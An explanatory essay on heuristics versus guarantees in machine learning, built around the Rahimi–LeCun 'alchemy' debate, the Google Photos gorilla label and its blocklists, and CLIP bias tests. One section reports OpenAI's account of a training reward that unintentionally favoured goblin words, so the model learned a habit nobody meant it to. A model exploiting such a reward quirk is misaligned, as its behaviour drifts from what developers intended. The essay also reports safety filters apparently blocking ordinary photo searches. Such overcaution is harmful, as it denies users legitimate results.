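# Heuristics or laws: can AI systems be trusted without general theoretical guarantees?

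## Rules of thumb, laws and guarantees in machine learning

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older programs followed rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, speech recognition, chatbots and software that reads medical scans are all built this way. Developers work mostly by trial and error. They try a design, test it on examples held back from training, keep it if it beats the previous one, release it, and patch it when users find faults. Few of these systems come with a theory that anyone could have used to predict their behaviour beforehand. Researchers have argued for years about whether a good track record is enough to trust a system in a new situation, or whether trust requires some general statement, proved or measured, about what the system will do there.

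Photo-labelling software is a useful example because its workings are simple to describe and one of its failures became notorious. In 2015 Google Photos labelled Black people as "gorillas", and Google responded by blocking the label.

### How an image labeller works

An image labeller takes a photograph and returns words for what it shows, such as "beach", "dog" or "birthday", so that people can search their pictures without having captioned them. It uses a classifier, a model that gives each possible label a score for an input. LeCun (2015), in a review of deep learning written with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, describes how such a model is trained. Engineers collect a large set of images and label each with the right category. When they feed an image to the untrained model, it returns a score for each category, and the right category is unlikely to score highest. A formula called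 the objective function measures how far these scores are from the desired ones. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce that error. Apple reports that the network that labels pictures in iOS 16, a compact one built to run on a phone, has 16 million weights.

The standard way to turn the knobs is gradient descent. Let w stand for all the weights together and L(w) for the average error on the training photographs. The gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the program takes a small step the opposite way,

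w ← w − η ∇L(w),

and repeats this many thousands of times. The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If it is too large the error jumps about or grows; if it is too small, training drags on. The formula gives no value for it. François Chollet, a computer scientist at Google, complained in 2018 that researchers adopt pet methods for tuning it without understanding why one works better than another, and spoke of "folklore and magic spells", as Bownds (2018) quotes him.

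People decide which labels exist, which photographs the model learns from, and when the result is good enough to release, but nobody writes down what a dog looks like. *Improving Photo Search* (Rosenberg, 2013) describes those decisions for a labeller that Google launched that year. Rosenberg's team began with about 2,000 labels that a person could recognise by sight, drawn from the most popular ones on Google+ Photos. They used 5,000 training images per label, compared with 1,000 in ImageNet, the leading image recognition competition at the time. On their test set, the new network had double the average precision of the other approaches they had tried. They then cut the list to the 1,100 labels on which the model was most precise, and launched. The technique had gone from a university laboratory to the public in a little over six months.

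A product that labels photographs shows a label only if its score reaches a threshold. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a labeller called Rekognition, and its documentation, *DetectLabels*, uses the example of a photograph of a lighthouse on a shore. The label "lighthouse" gets 98.5%, "rock" 79.2% and "sea" 75.1%. The default threshold is 55%, so all three appear, but a customer who raises it to 80% will see only "lighthouse". Google sets the default for its own on-device labeller at 0.5. AWS also lets customers exclude labels by name, which is a form of blocklist, a list of labels or words that a product may not output or search for, whatever its model computes. Excluding a label doesn't change the model's weights, so a photograph still gets the same score for that label, but the user doesn't see it.

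### What the words mean

A heuristic, or rule of thumb, is a method that people keep because it has worked in practice, without a proof or theory of when it will work. The choice of learning rate is usually a heuristic, and so is the 55% threshold that AWS states without deriving it. The last layer of Rosenberg's network drew a single flat dividing surface between a label and everything else. Such surfaces are often poor at capturing a concept that has several very different appearances, yet the label "car" worked well on pictures of both car interiors and exteriors, which he calls surprising. The team had no theory that predicted this, but they shipped the network, which seems sensible given their test results. A heuristic may work nearly always, but its users don't know in advance where it will stop working.

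That matters most under distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was trained or tested on. Google's labeller faced such a shift from the start, because it was trained on images from the web but used on people's snapshots. A web picture of a flower tends to be a composed close-up, while in users' snapshots the flower shared the frame with other things, such as a fence or a path. Rosenberg reports that the network still performed well. A system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably on inputs unlike those in its training and testing, and this evidence suggests the labeller was robust to the change from web pictures to snapshots. It doesn't show that the labeller was robust to other changes, since a model can handle clutter well and still fail in bad light.

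Engineers deal with this by trying to anticipate the shifts. Apple tests its labeller partly on photo libraries that its staff assemble to mimic a typical user's. It also gathers feedback from internal trials and fixes what it calls soft spots by collecting more data on the diverse appearance of subjects, poor lighting, older camera sensors and changes in resolution. How much this careful procedure catches depends on which differences somebody thought to look for or happened to come across in the trials.

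A guarantee requires a specification, which is an exact statement of the behaviour a system must show, against which someone can check it. Apple had something close to a specification for speed: the labeller had to respond within tens of milliseconds, and on an iPhone 13 it runs all its tasks in under 9.7 milliseconds. For the labels, Apple had targets on test sets. Its compact model put the right answer among its top five guesses on 80.4% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 87.5% for a much larger network that Apple built for comparison. Apple released the compact model because it met the internal targets for the product. Such targets are useful, but they fall far short of a specification of correct labelling, which would have to state which labels are acceptable for every possible arrangement of pixels. Nobody can write that down for "dog", which is the main reason to learn it from examples.

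Test scores also leave out what kind of error the machine makes. Rosenberg's network mistook a donkey for a dog and a banana slug for a snake, and he was pleased that its mistakes looked reasonable to people. A simple count of errors gives these the same weight as mistaking a person for an animal.

A guarantee is a statement that a named property holds, always or with a stated probability, if listed assumptions are true. The choice of property therefore matters as much as the certainty. For example, "the label 'gorilla' never appears on screen" is an exact specification that a blocklist meets, and a programmer can confirm this by reading the few lines of code that apply the filter. In this narrow sense the blocklist is the best-guaranteed part of the product, but the guarantee doesn't cover which other label the same photograph will get.

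A law is a general statement that predicts a system's behaviour over a stated range of conditions. Some laws are theorems and others are measured regularities, and much confusion in this field comes from using the word "theory" for both.

### Three things called theory

The threshold shows the difference well. At a given setting, a labeller's precision is the share of displayed labels that are correct, and its recall is the share of all the correct labels that the product displays. Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models* tells customers that a higher threshold will typically increase precision and lower recall. The claims about precision and recall have quite different standing.

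The half about recall can be proved. Recall is the number of correct labels on display divided by the number of correct labels that exist. Raising the threshold can only remove labels from the screen, so the first number cannot go up, while the second stays fixed. Recall therefore cannot rise. This holds for every model and every collection of photographs, even the hardest one an opponent could assemble, so mathematicians call it a worst-case theorem.

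Precision, by contrast, usually rises with the threshold, because high scores usually go with correct labels, but it can also fall. Suppose a product displays ten labels, eight of them correct. If a higher threshold removes two of the correct ones, precision drops from 80% to 75%. Google Cloud's sentence is right to include the word "typically", because the rise in precision is a pattern measured in the cases people have looked at.

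That regularity becomes firmer if we assume that the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match frequencies, so that nine in ten of the labels scored 0.9 are correct. At a threshold of 0.9, every displayed label scored 0.9 or more, so on average at least nine in ten will be correct. Raising the threshold also can no longer lower the expected precision. Both results are statements about probability, and they depend on the scores being calibrated on the photographs that users actually have. If engineers checked calibration on web images and users bring snapshots, the conclusion may be false even though the reasoning is valid.

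A manager deciding whether to release the product would learn something different from each kind of claim. A worst-case theorem rules out a particular outcome, whatever users upload. A probability statement gives the error rate to expect if users' photographs resemble the ones the assumption describes. A measured regularity gives a reasonable expectation as long as conditions stay within the range where people measured it, but doesn't show what would end it. The manager could have all three for the threshold and still not know who appears in the one in ten photographs that are labelled wrongly, because a guarantee about an average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. They might be spread evenly over harmless confusions of donkeys with dogs, or fall heavily on one group of people.

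### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, and Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had become known for methods that came with probability statements of this kind. In *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* (2008), they studied networks in which random choice replaces part of the usual training. They identified conditions under which such networks classify well and bounded the error on test data in terms of dataset size and the number of random components. In December 2017, an earlier paper of theirs on random features won the "test of time" award at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main conference. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy.

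Rahimi meant the comparison with alchemy fairly literally. Alchemists worked by trial and error and had real successes. According to *LeCun vs Rahimi*, Synced's news report on the exchange, he credited them with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, much as machine learning had produced systems that recognise voices and beat people at Go. But alchemists also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and their methods gave them no way to tell which of their beliefs were sound. Rahimi accepted that alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but he worried that the field now built systems that govern health care and influence elections. He wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

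Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and had developed the kind of network that image labellers use, replied the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before the aerodynamics of flight, radio before information theory, and the computer before computer science. He said this happens because theorists, left to themselves, study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only after it has become important in practice. He therefore likened criticising engineers for lacking a theory to criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later worked out the limits of all such engines.

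LeCun also thought the attitude dangerous, citing the history of his own field. The error L(w) of a neural network is non-convex, which means it can have many valleys, and a program moving downhill may stop in one far from the lowest. No theorem guaranteed that training would succeed, although in practice it did. He said researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years in favour of convex methods, whose error has a single valley and whose training they could prove would succeed. He included "random feature methods" among those they had settled for, a dig at the work that had just won the prize. He compared choosing methods because you can prove things about them to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

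Rahimi replied within hours, and his reply resolved much of the disagreement. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help" and that he saw the problem as one of teaching, not theory. In his view, a few people had built up an intuition for making these systems work, but newcomers could not learn it from them because the field discussed entire models and never the small parts. He asked for simple experiments and simple theorems to pass on the insight. He also praised the alchemical approach for its speed.

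A few days later, Rahimi and Recht (2017) went further in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, arguing that the most important part of rigour was better empiricism, like the controlled experiments of physicists. They wanted researchers to put more effort into justifying their methods without inventing less, and they called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. They also corrected evidence from their speech, which had cited cases in which training broke down for no visible reason. A colleague had found that one of these was caused by an ordinary software bug. The program used Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, and a change in rounding had turned its β₂ setting from 0.999 into 1. Adam divides by 1 − β₂ᵗ, where t counts the steps, so the program was dividing by zero. Two other cases survived scrutiny, and in those, adding the same numbers in a different order could send gradient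 descent to a dramatically different solution.

According to the addendum, practitioners adjust the design of a network until gradient descent can fit it, so the networks in use are those that happen to suit that method. An optimiser that lowers training error faster can give worse results on test data. The good record belongs to the combination of parts, so an engineer who replaces one of them cannot assume that the new system will work as well.

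### Invention and reliance

Some of the disagreement between Rahimi and LeCun was only apparent. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a commentary from the week of the conference, argues that LeCun was answering points Rahimi had not made, though it calls his remarks on the different roles of tricks, evidence and theory good in themselves. Yiran Chen of Duke University, quoted by Synced, considered the two positions compatible, since Rahimi held that the field lacks an explanation and should work on one, while LeCun held that the methods can solve problems without it. LeCun's misreading is understandable, because Rahimi was accepting a prize for work with provable bounds when he told a hall full of engineers that they were alchemists, and so he sounded as if he wanted more theorems.

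Two disagreements remain. The first is whether asking for justification slows the field. Rahimi and Recht said that they were not asking it to slow down, but LeCun's story about the lost decade suggests that a demand for justification can unintentionally have that effect if researchers come to prefer the methods they can justify. The second is whether simple theorems about neural networks exist to be found. In a later reply that Synced reports, LeCun agreed that simple theorems are good but doubted that neural networks have simple ones of their own, just as physicists have no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity or for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. He may be right, but engineers rely on aircraft without such a formula, since they know the equations and can solve them numerically for a given wing. For a labeller, researchers know the arithmetic inside the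 network exactly but have no equation for the photographs that people will take.

More fundamentally, the two men were answering different questions. LeCun's examples are about invention, and he seems to be right that a person who wants to build something new would be foolish to wait for the theory. Rahimi's worry about health care is about how much the rest of us should rely on an invention once it exists. The steam engine came before thermodynamics, but that does not show that early boilers were safe to stand near. LeCun's reply does not address the health care worry.

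Cryptography bears on both questions. In the Windows on Theory post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak says that when he teaches cryptography he often likens its state before Claude Shannon, and before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, to alchemy. He does not develop the comparison, but the history supports it. People made ciphers for centuries without a theory, which fits LeCun's pattern. They trusted a cipher because they knew of nobody who had broken it, and they were often the last to hear when somebody did. Theory later brought an exact definition of "secure" and conditional guarantees that breaking a given system would require solving a problem mathematicians believe to be hard. Such a guarantee still rests on an unproved belief, but the belief is explicit, so anyone can try to refute it. A labeller has no counterpart to the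 definition, so it is further from such a guarantee than the shortage of theorems alone would suggest.

Barak concedes much of LeCun's argument. He recalls that Jack Edmonds, in the paper that defined the standard mathematical notion of an efficient algorithm, warned that no rigid criterion should hold back algorithms that work in practice but fail to meet it. Barak agrees that someone looking for lost keys should search where they fell, but he defends starting under the street light and working outwards when the aim is to map the ground.

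*Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, Hutson's report in *Science*, describes a paper that Rahimi and his collaborators presented in April 2018, after his speech. The paper gives examples of the alchemy problem and prescribes ways to make research more rigorous. Bownds reproduces two of these remedies, neither of which yields a theorem. In an ablation study, researchers delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributes. In a sliced analysis, they break down its performance in detail to see whether a gain in one area has come with a loss in another. For a labeller, this might mean separate error rates for dim photographs, for old cameras, or for people with darker skin. Such figures can expose a fault that the overall average hides, but only in the categories that somebody chose to examine.

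The word "alchemy" stayed in use after Rahimi's speech. Kolter (2024), in *Is this really science?*, a keynote at a NeurIPS workshop on scientific methods for understanding neural networks, offered "a lukewarm defense of alchemy" in its subtitle, and researchers were still making the case for a theory of deep learning in 2026. Rahimi's concession has held up less well. He judged systems by what they were used for and accepted trial and error for photo sharing, two years after a photo service had labelled Black people as gorillas. Most labelling mistakes are as harmless as he assumed, but whether trial and error is good enough depends on the worst mistake a system can make and whom it harms.

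## The photo-labelling errors and the decision to block labels

Google released Photos as a separate app in May 2015. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a web developer in New York, noticed that the app had sorted his pictures by subject. It had labelled his brother's graduation correctly, but it had labelled a series of concert photographs of him and a friend, both of whom are Black, as "gorillas". In a September 2015 radio interview, WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*, he explained that the comparison of Black people with apes goes back to the days of slavery.

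He posted the result on Twitter and asked what sample images Google had used to get it. Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, replied there, and International Business Times' *Google racist blunder* quotes him as saying that the error was "100% not OK" and high on his list of bugs that nobody ever wants to see. According to WNYC, Google resolved the matter within 14 hours. On 1 July a company representative told the news agency AFP that Google was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and was taking immediate action to stop such results from appearing (AFP report in The Express Tribune, *Google apologises after photo app tags black couple as 'gorillas'*, 2015).

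Google immediately removed the label, which Android Authority described at the time as at least a temporary solution. Zunger promised longer-term work on what he called linguistics, meaning words to be careful about in photographs of people, and on image recognition itself, such as better recognition of dark-skinned faces. Nearly all the public evidence since 2015 concerns the work on words, which changes what the product shows but not what the model computes.

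Zunger also said that Google's software had earlier labelled people of all races as dogs, "for similar reasons". If he was right, the model's confusion of people with animals was not limited to one race, and the later error did so much more harm because of a history that the model could not learn from pictures. But he gave no figures, so his remark does not show whether the model made such mistakes equally often for everyone.

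The label disappeared quickly, but it affected the people in the photograph for longer. In *Commercially Encoded Perspectives, Communally Decoded Intent* (2025), Alciné writes that he had to hide his friend's identity for two years and that he moved from New York to California.

### Tests by outsiders

In early 2018 Tom Simonite of Wired loaded Google Photos with 40,000 images, many of them of animals. His report, excerpted in Slashdot's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*, found the app impressive at finding animals such as pandas and poodles, but it returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for "baboon", "gibbon", "marmoset" and "orangutan" worked well, and "capuchin" found capuchin monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had blocked "gorilla" since 2015 and now also blocked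 the other three words. According to DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it*, the spokesperson added that image labelling was still early and "nowhere near perfect".

Apple's customers found the same gap the following year. *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019), a blog post about iPhone search, reports that typing "gorilla" returned nothing, although the writer had photographs of gorillas. A month later an iPhone owner complained on Apple's support forum, in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), that search worked perfectly for cars, doors, dogs and trees but found nothing for "monkey". When the owner searched for "animals", the monkeys appeared along with the other animals.

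The New York Times ran a broader comparison in May 2023, using 44 images of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* summarises the results. Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates. Apple Photos also found particular animals accurately and failed on most primates. *Incident 587* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that Microsoft OneDrive failed to identify any animals in the newspaper's test and that Amazon Photos applied its labels too broadly. These results don't support Business 2 Community's report that Amazon and Microsoft had also disabled the gorilla label. OneDrive's failure on all animals suggests a weak labeller, and Amazon Photos evidently hadn't blocked primate words,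 because it returned too many animals for them.

Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" in Google Photos worked when Wired tested them in 2018 but failed when the Times tested them in 2023. The two tests used different pictures, so the comparison isn't exact, but Google seems to have lengthened its list of blocked labels in the meantime. It is odd for a temporary measure to expand over five years in which image recognition improved a great deal.

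Forty-four images are enough to detect a block, because a labeller that finds kangaroos but returns nothing for five different primate words is very unlikely to be failing by accident. They are far too few to measure how often a model mistakes a person for an ape, and neither test could have measured that with any number of images, since the app would hide the label that would reveal the mistake. The searches for gorillas established what Google had done about the word, but people outside the company still knew no more about the state of the model than they had in 2015.

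Nobody appears to have published a comparable test since 2023. Google has added Ask Photos, a search function that runs on its Gemini language models and accepts whole questions. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that it often struggles with simple tasks such as finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. The old block may be the cause, but the search may also just be poor, since the same users complained that it could no longer find text in their pictures. It is therefore unclear whether the primate block has changed since May 2023.

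### Where a blocklist acts

When a picture arrives in an app of this kind, the classifier scores every label, and the app files the picture under the labels that reach the threshold. When the user searches for a word, the app looks up the pictures filed under it. A developer can add a blocklist at either step. If a label is blocked, the app discards it after the model has scored the picture, so it files nothing there. If a search word is blocked, the app returns no results for it, even if pictures are filed under that word. Google told Wired that it had censored "gorilla" from both searches and image tags.

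In symbols, let s(x, ℓ) be the score that the model gives label ℓ on photograph x, t the threshold, and B the blocklist. The labels that the app shows are

D(x) = { ℓ : s(x, ℓ) ≥ t and ℓ is not in B }.

If "gorilla" is in B, it is absent from D(x) for every photograph x and every possible set of scores. This worst-case guarantee still holds if the model is replaced, because it does not depend on how the scores are produced.

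Blocking a label doesn't change the model's scores. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a Black woman 0.8 for "gorilla", 0.7 for "animal" and 0.3 for "person", and the threshold is 0.55. Blocking "gorilla" removes that label, but the app still files her under "animal", and a search for people still misses her. The "animal" label is also offensive, so the developer has to decide whether to block it too. Flickr, another photo service, had received complaints about tagging people as "animals", according to WNYC. Leftover labels like this may be why Google's list of blocked words grew from one to four and then apparently to more, though Google hasn't said so.

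Outsiders can sometimes work out which part of a system is blocked. When the Times searched Apple Photos for "gorilla", it found pictures with the word printed in them, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. The app therefore accepts the word as a search term and matches it against text in pictures, so the gap must be in the labels for what a picture shows. The forum complaint about monkeys fits this, because the phone had filed those pictures under "animals" but not as monkeys. This does not quite prove that the phone's model could tell a monkey from other animals, since a model with only a general "animal" label would produce the same result.

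Google Lens, which identifies things in a photograph and searches the web for similar pictures, gives better evidence. When the Times gave it a picture of a gorilla in 2023, Lens withheld the label and offered only visual matches, which were pictures of other gorillas. Lens could therefore pick out gorillas from other pictures on the web, even though it didn't name them. But the test doesn't show what Lens would have matched with a badly lit photograph of a Black man, which is the case the block exists for.

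Another weakness of a search-side block is that people have more than one word for most things. In August 2026 a Reddit user reported that Google Photos returned nothing for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", although cannabis is legal where the user lives. Searching for "hemp" brought up the expected pictures. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), which covered the complaint, adds that "beer", "alcohol" and "cigarette" all work. So the app had evidently labelled the cannabis pictures and blocked only certain words for them. Android Authority suspects that Gemini's safety filters treat a search of one's own photographs like a request to a chatbot. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* gives this some support, since it makes the feature subject to the company's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. But the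 user said that classic search, which doesn't use Gemini, also failed, which Gemini's filters would not explain. The report relies on one user's account, and Google had not replied when it was published.

A blocklist therefore guarantees only that one product will not output a particular string of letters. It does not cover synonyms or any other product that uses a similar model.

A company can also only block labels that its product can do without. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching his iPhone for "dog", to find pictures of his wife's late pet, and getting a portrait of his grandmother Anna, a Ghanaian woman who lived past a hundred. "Dog" is as insulting here as "gorilla", but Apple can hardly block it, because so many people photograph their dogs. Damien found no way to mark the result as wrong, so the portrait will come up every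 time unless he deletes it. He acknowledges that the error affected only one picture in a library where Anna appears several times, and that it was a black-and-white portrait in which he had deliberately set her dark skin against a white shirt. He thinks this contrast caused the error, and it may have, but a single picture can't settle it. Still, the case is strikingly similar to what Zunger said about dogs ten years earlier at a different company.

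### Defenders and critics of the block

A Google spokesman told the Times in 2023 that the company had stopped its app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who joined Google after the incident and helped found its Ethical AI group, agreed and supported removing the label, at least for a while. People rarely need software to find gorillas for them, but when it labels a Black person as a gorilla, a user sees an old racist insult attached to a picture of their friend.

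As a judgement about one label, this is hard to fault. A user who can't find the gorilla can scroll back to the day at the zoo, while Alciné had no comparably easy remedy. Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind deep learning, gave another reason in the WNYC programme. He said that to stop a machine from making offensive mistakes, people would have to tell it why specific mistakes are wrong, using thousands or millions of examples rather than two or three. Asked whether companies should use deep learning at all if this could happen, he answered that it was their choice and that they would have to deal with the mistakes that will occur. On that view, some kind of output filter is part of running such a system.

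Critics are mainly concerned with what the continued block implies about the rest of the software. Abeba Birhane, who studies bias in AI systems, wrote after the 2023 test that Google and Apple had removed the primates from their categories without addressing the root cause. Vicente Ordóñez, who works on computer vision at Rice University, asked how anyone could trust the software in other situations if the companies left this problem unresolved. Alciné told the Times that he would never have faith in such systems.

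The block is not in itself evidence that the fault persists. Ordóñez thought that Google and Apple might by then have been able to tell people from apes, and might have kept the block because they feared what one more error would do to their reputation. With over 1.5 billion monthly users, even a very low error rate could produce one. Even so, the company with the best access to the model, and a strong commercial reason to show off its progress, was still not confident enough in 2023 to let it apply the label. Someone deciding whether to rely on similar software for a more serious purpose can reasonably treat that as a sign of how far its makers trust it.

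Mitchell and Ordóñez can both be right, since she was judging a product decision and he was judging the evidence about a model. People go wrong when they treat the word's disappearance as evidence that the model has been repaired. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, said Google had "only patched over the problem", and it had found a similar case elsewhere in the company. In 2012 the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble wrote that Google's first result for "Black girls" was a pornographic site. Such sites soon disappeared from the results, but The Markup later found the same association in a Google tool that suggests search terms to advertisers, and concluded that Google had not fixed the underlying issue.

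### Similar errors in other products

The early app was not the only product to confuse people with animals, so blocking its labels may not have been enough. The 2023 Times report retold in prog.world's *Why Google and Apple Photo Search Can’t Find Monkeys* describes a fault in Google's Nest home security camera, which took some Black people for animals in internal testing. Google fixed the fault before customers got the product. A security camera has to distinguish visitors from passing animals, so blocking the labels would have made it useless, and the developers had to work on the recognition itself.

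The Nest case is evidence for both sides. It supports the critics' worry that blocking a label in one product does not prevent the same error in the next. It also shows trial and error working as its supporters say it should, because testers found the fault before any customer did. Presumably it helped that people at Google knew to look for this mistake after 2015. How they fixed the fault and checked that the fix held is not public.

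In September 2021, Facebook automatically asked people who had watched a video featuring Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about primates. Facebook apologised and switched off the recommendation feature. Its testers hadn't caught the fault, even though this was six years after Alciné's report, which every team working on image labels at a large company must have known about. Evidently, a company that knows about a fault in somebody else's product won't necessarily test for it in all of its own.

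Google has also tried a milder remedy than blocking. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes an error in the image labeller that Google sells to other businesses. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the labeller gave a hand-held thermometer very different labels depending on the skin tone in the image, and it labelled the device a gun when the skin was dark. Few training sets at the time contained many such thermometers, so the model had no good label for the device and assigned a bad one. Google kept the firearm label and adjusted its confidence scores.

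The two remedies work in similar ways. If the adjustment lowered the score for firearms, it had the same effect as raising the threshold for that one label, and a blocklist is equivalent to a threshold that no score can reach. Both reduce false alarms but also lower recall, so the labeller may now miss some real guns, much as the photo app misses all real gorillas. Neither makes the model better at recognising a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, accepted that Google had fixed the issue the group reported but thought the problem was probably much broader.

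### What is known about the cause

The usual explanation of the 2015 error is that Google had too few photographs of Black people in its training data. PetaPixel attributes this explanation to Google, but the Times got it from former employees who had worked on the technology. It is plausible, because a model trained on few dark-skinned faces has little opportunity to learn which features distinguish them from other dark shapes. Rosenberg gave the number of training images per label for the 2013 labeller, but that number doesn't show who was in them. The former employees gave their account years after the event and without published data, so nobody outside Google can check it.

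People also disagree about some of the facts. Alciné recalls that several public figures of colour defended Google at the time, saying it had taken care to include diverse people in its photo collection. Even if it had, the collection could have been too small or too uniform in its lighting. Alciné doesn't think data alone would settle the matter. He argues that a company can collect enough data to satisfy its internal checks without getting rid of old assumptions about how the technology should work. He points out that the makers of photographic film developed it around white skin, and quotes Earl Kage, a former research manager at Kodak, as saying that nobody there had treated black skin as a serious problem. If a similar bias survives in cameras or in the way people set their exposure, part of the fault is in the photograph before any classifier processes it.

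AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* adds more possible causes. The training sets may contain few Black people, the workers who tagged the pictures may have used racist tropes on purpose, or the engineers may not have optimised their models for fairness. Each cause would need a different fix. Adding photographs wouldn't correct malicious tags, for example, and even with accurate tags, a training procedure that looks only at average error could miss errors on a small group. AlgorithmWatch concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit. Outsiders can't infer the cause from a blocked label, since the block looks the same in each case.

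A developer with full access can do much better, as OpenAI showed in 2026 with a less serious problem. Its language models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and of "gremlin" by 52%, after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The staff didn't find this especially alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase.

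This time the investigators looked at where the words occurred. ChatGPT offered its users a choice of personalities, and one of them, called "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. This suggested that the cause was in training. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of the kind that score well. OpenAI had used one such score to encourage the Nerdy style. The investigators compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the Nerdy score was higher for the answers with creature words, which nobody had intended.

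The goblins also appeared in conversations where the user hadn't chosen Nerdy. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction, so the habit was spreading beyond the setting that OpenAI had rewarded. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers contained the tic, the model produced more answers with it, and developers used some of the model's answers as examples for further training. A search of the training data for the next model, GPT-5.5, found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

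OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When employees tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, they saw the goblins at once, and OpenAI added an instruction against them. The instruction lists all six creatures, according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*. It was a stopgap for a model that already had the habit, while the changes to training were meant to prevent it in later models. The instruction is a weaker ban than Google's filter, which deletes a word after the model has produced it, because an instruction is just more text for the model to read and the model may fail to follow it.

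The goblin inquiry is OpenAI's account of its own work, and the habit was harmless enough to joke about, which probably made the account easier to publish. Still, it includes a measured rate before and after, a comparison that isolates one part of the training, and a change to that part, all of which are missing from the record of the photo labels. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so anyone can see how the model talks without it. Google Photos has no such switch, so an outsider would have to ask Google whether its model still confuses Black people with gorillas.

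## Experiments on the causes of offensive labels and on fixes other than blocking

Researchers with direct access to a model can run tests that outsiders can't run on Google Photos. They can add offensive labels to a list of ordinary ones and count how often the model assigns the offensive ones, then change one thing, such as the list of labels or the training data, and count again. In 2021, OpenAI published the experiment closest to the Google Photos case. It tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

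### The CLIP labelling test

Google's 2013 labeller had a fixed list of 1,100 labels, but CLIP has no list. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on images paired with the text that accompanied them. The model turns each picture and each piece of text into a row of numbers, and training makes the rows similar when the picture and text belong together. A developer can then type in any set of labels. CLIP computes a scaled similarity s(x, ℓ) between photograph x and each label ℓ, and converts the similarities into shares that add up to 1:

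p(ℓ | x) = exp(s(x, ℓ)) / Σₖ exp(s(x, k)),

where the sum runs over every label k that the developer typed in. The labels therefore compete, and a label's share depends on which others are on the list.

For the test, OpenAI used 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection of faces designed to balance age, gender and race. CLIP assigned each portrait one label from a fixed list. Fourteen of the labels combined FairFace's seven racial categories with its two genders. The others were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All the portraits showed people, so every animal label was an error, and every crime label was unfounded because a portrait can't show that someone is a criminal.

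CLIP gave an animal label to 4.9% of the portraits and a crime label to 16.5% of the men and 9.8% of the women. The rates varied widely by race:

| FairFace category | Animal labels | Crime labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

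The high rate for Black portraits is unlikely to be due to chance. *Evaluating CLIP*, a follow-up paper from OpenAI (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), gives a confidence interval of 12.6% to 16.4% for that rate, and no other group had a rate above 8%.

When OpenAI had CLIP classify only gender, it was right on 96.7% of the Black portraits and 95.9% of the White ones, so it was not simply bad at Black faces. An engineer who checked gender accuracy for each group would have seen no sign of the animal labels. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't call a model "better" just because it is more accurate on a chosen test.

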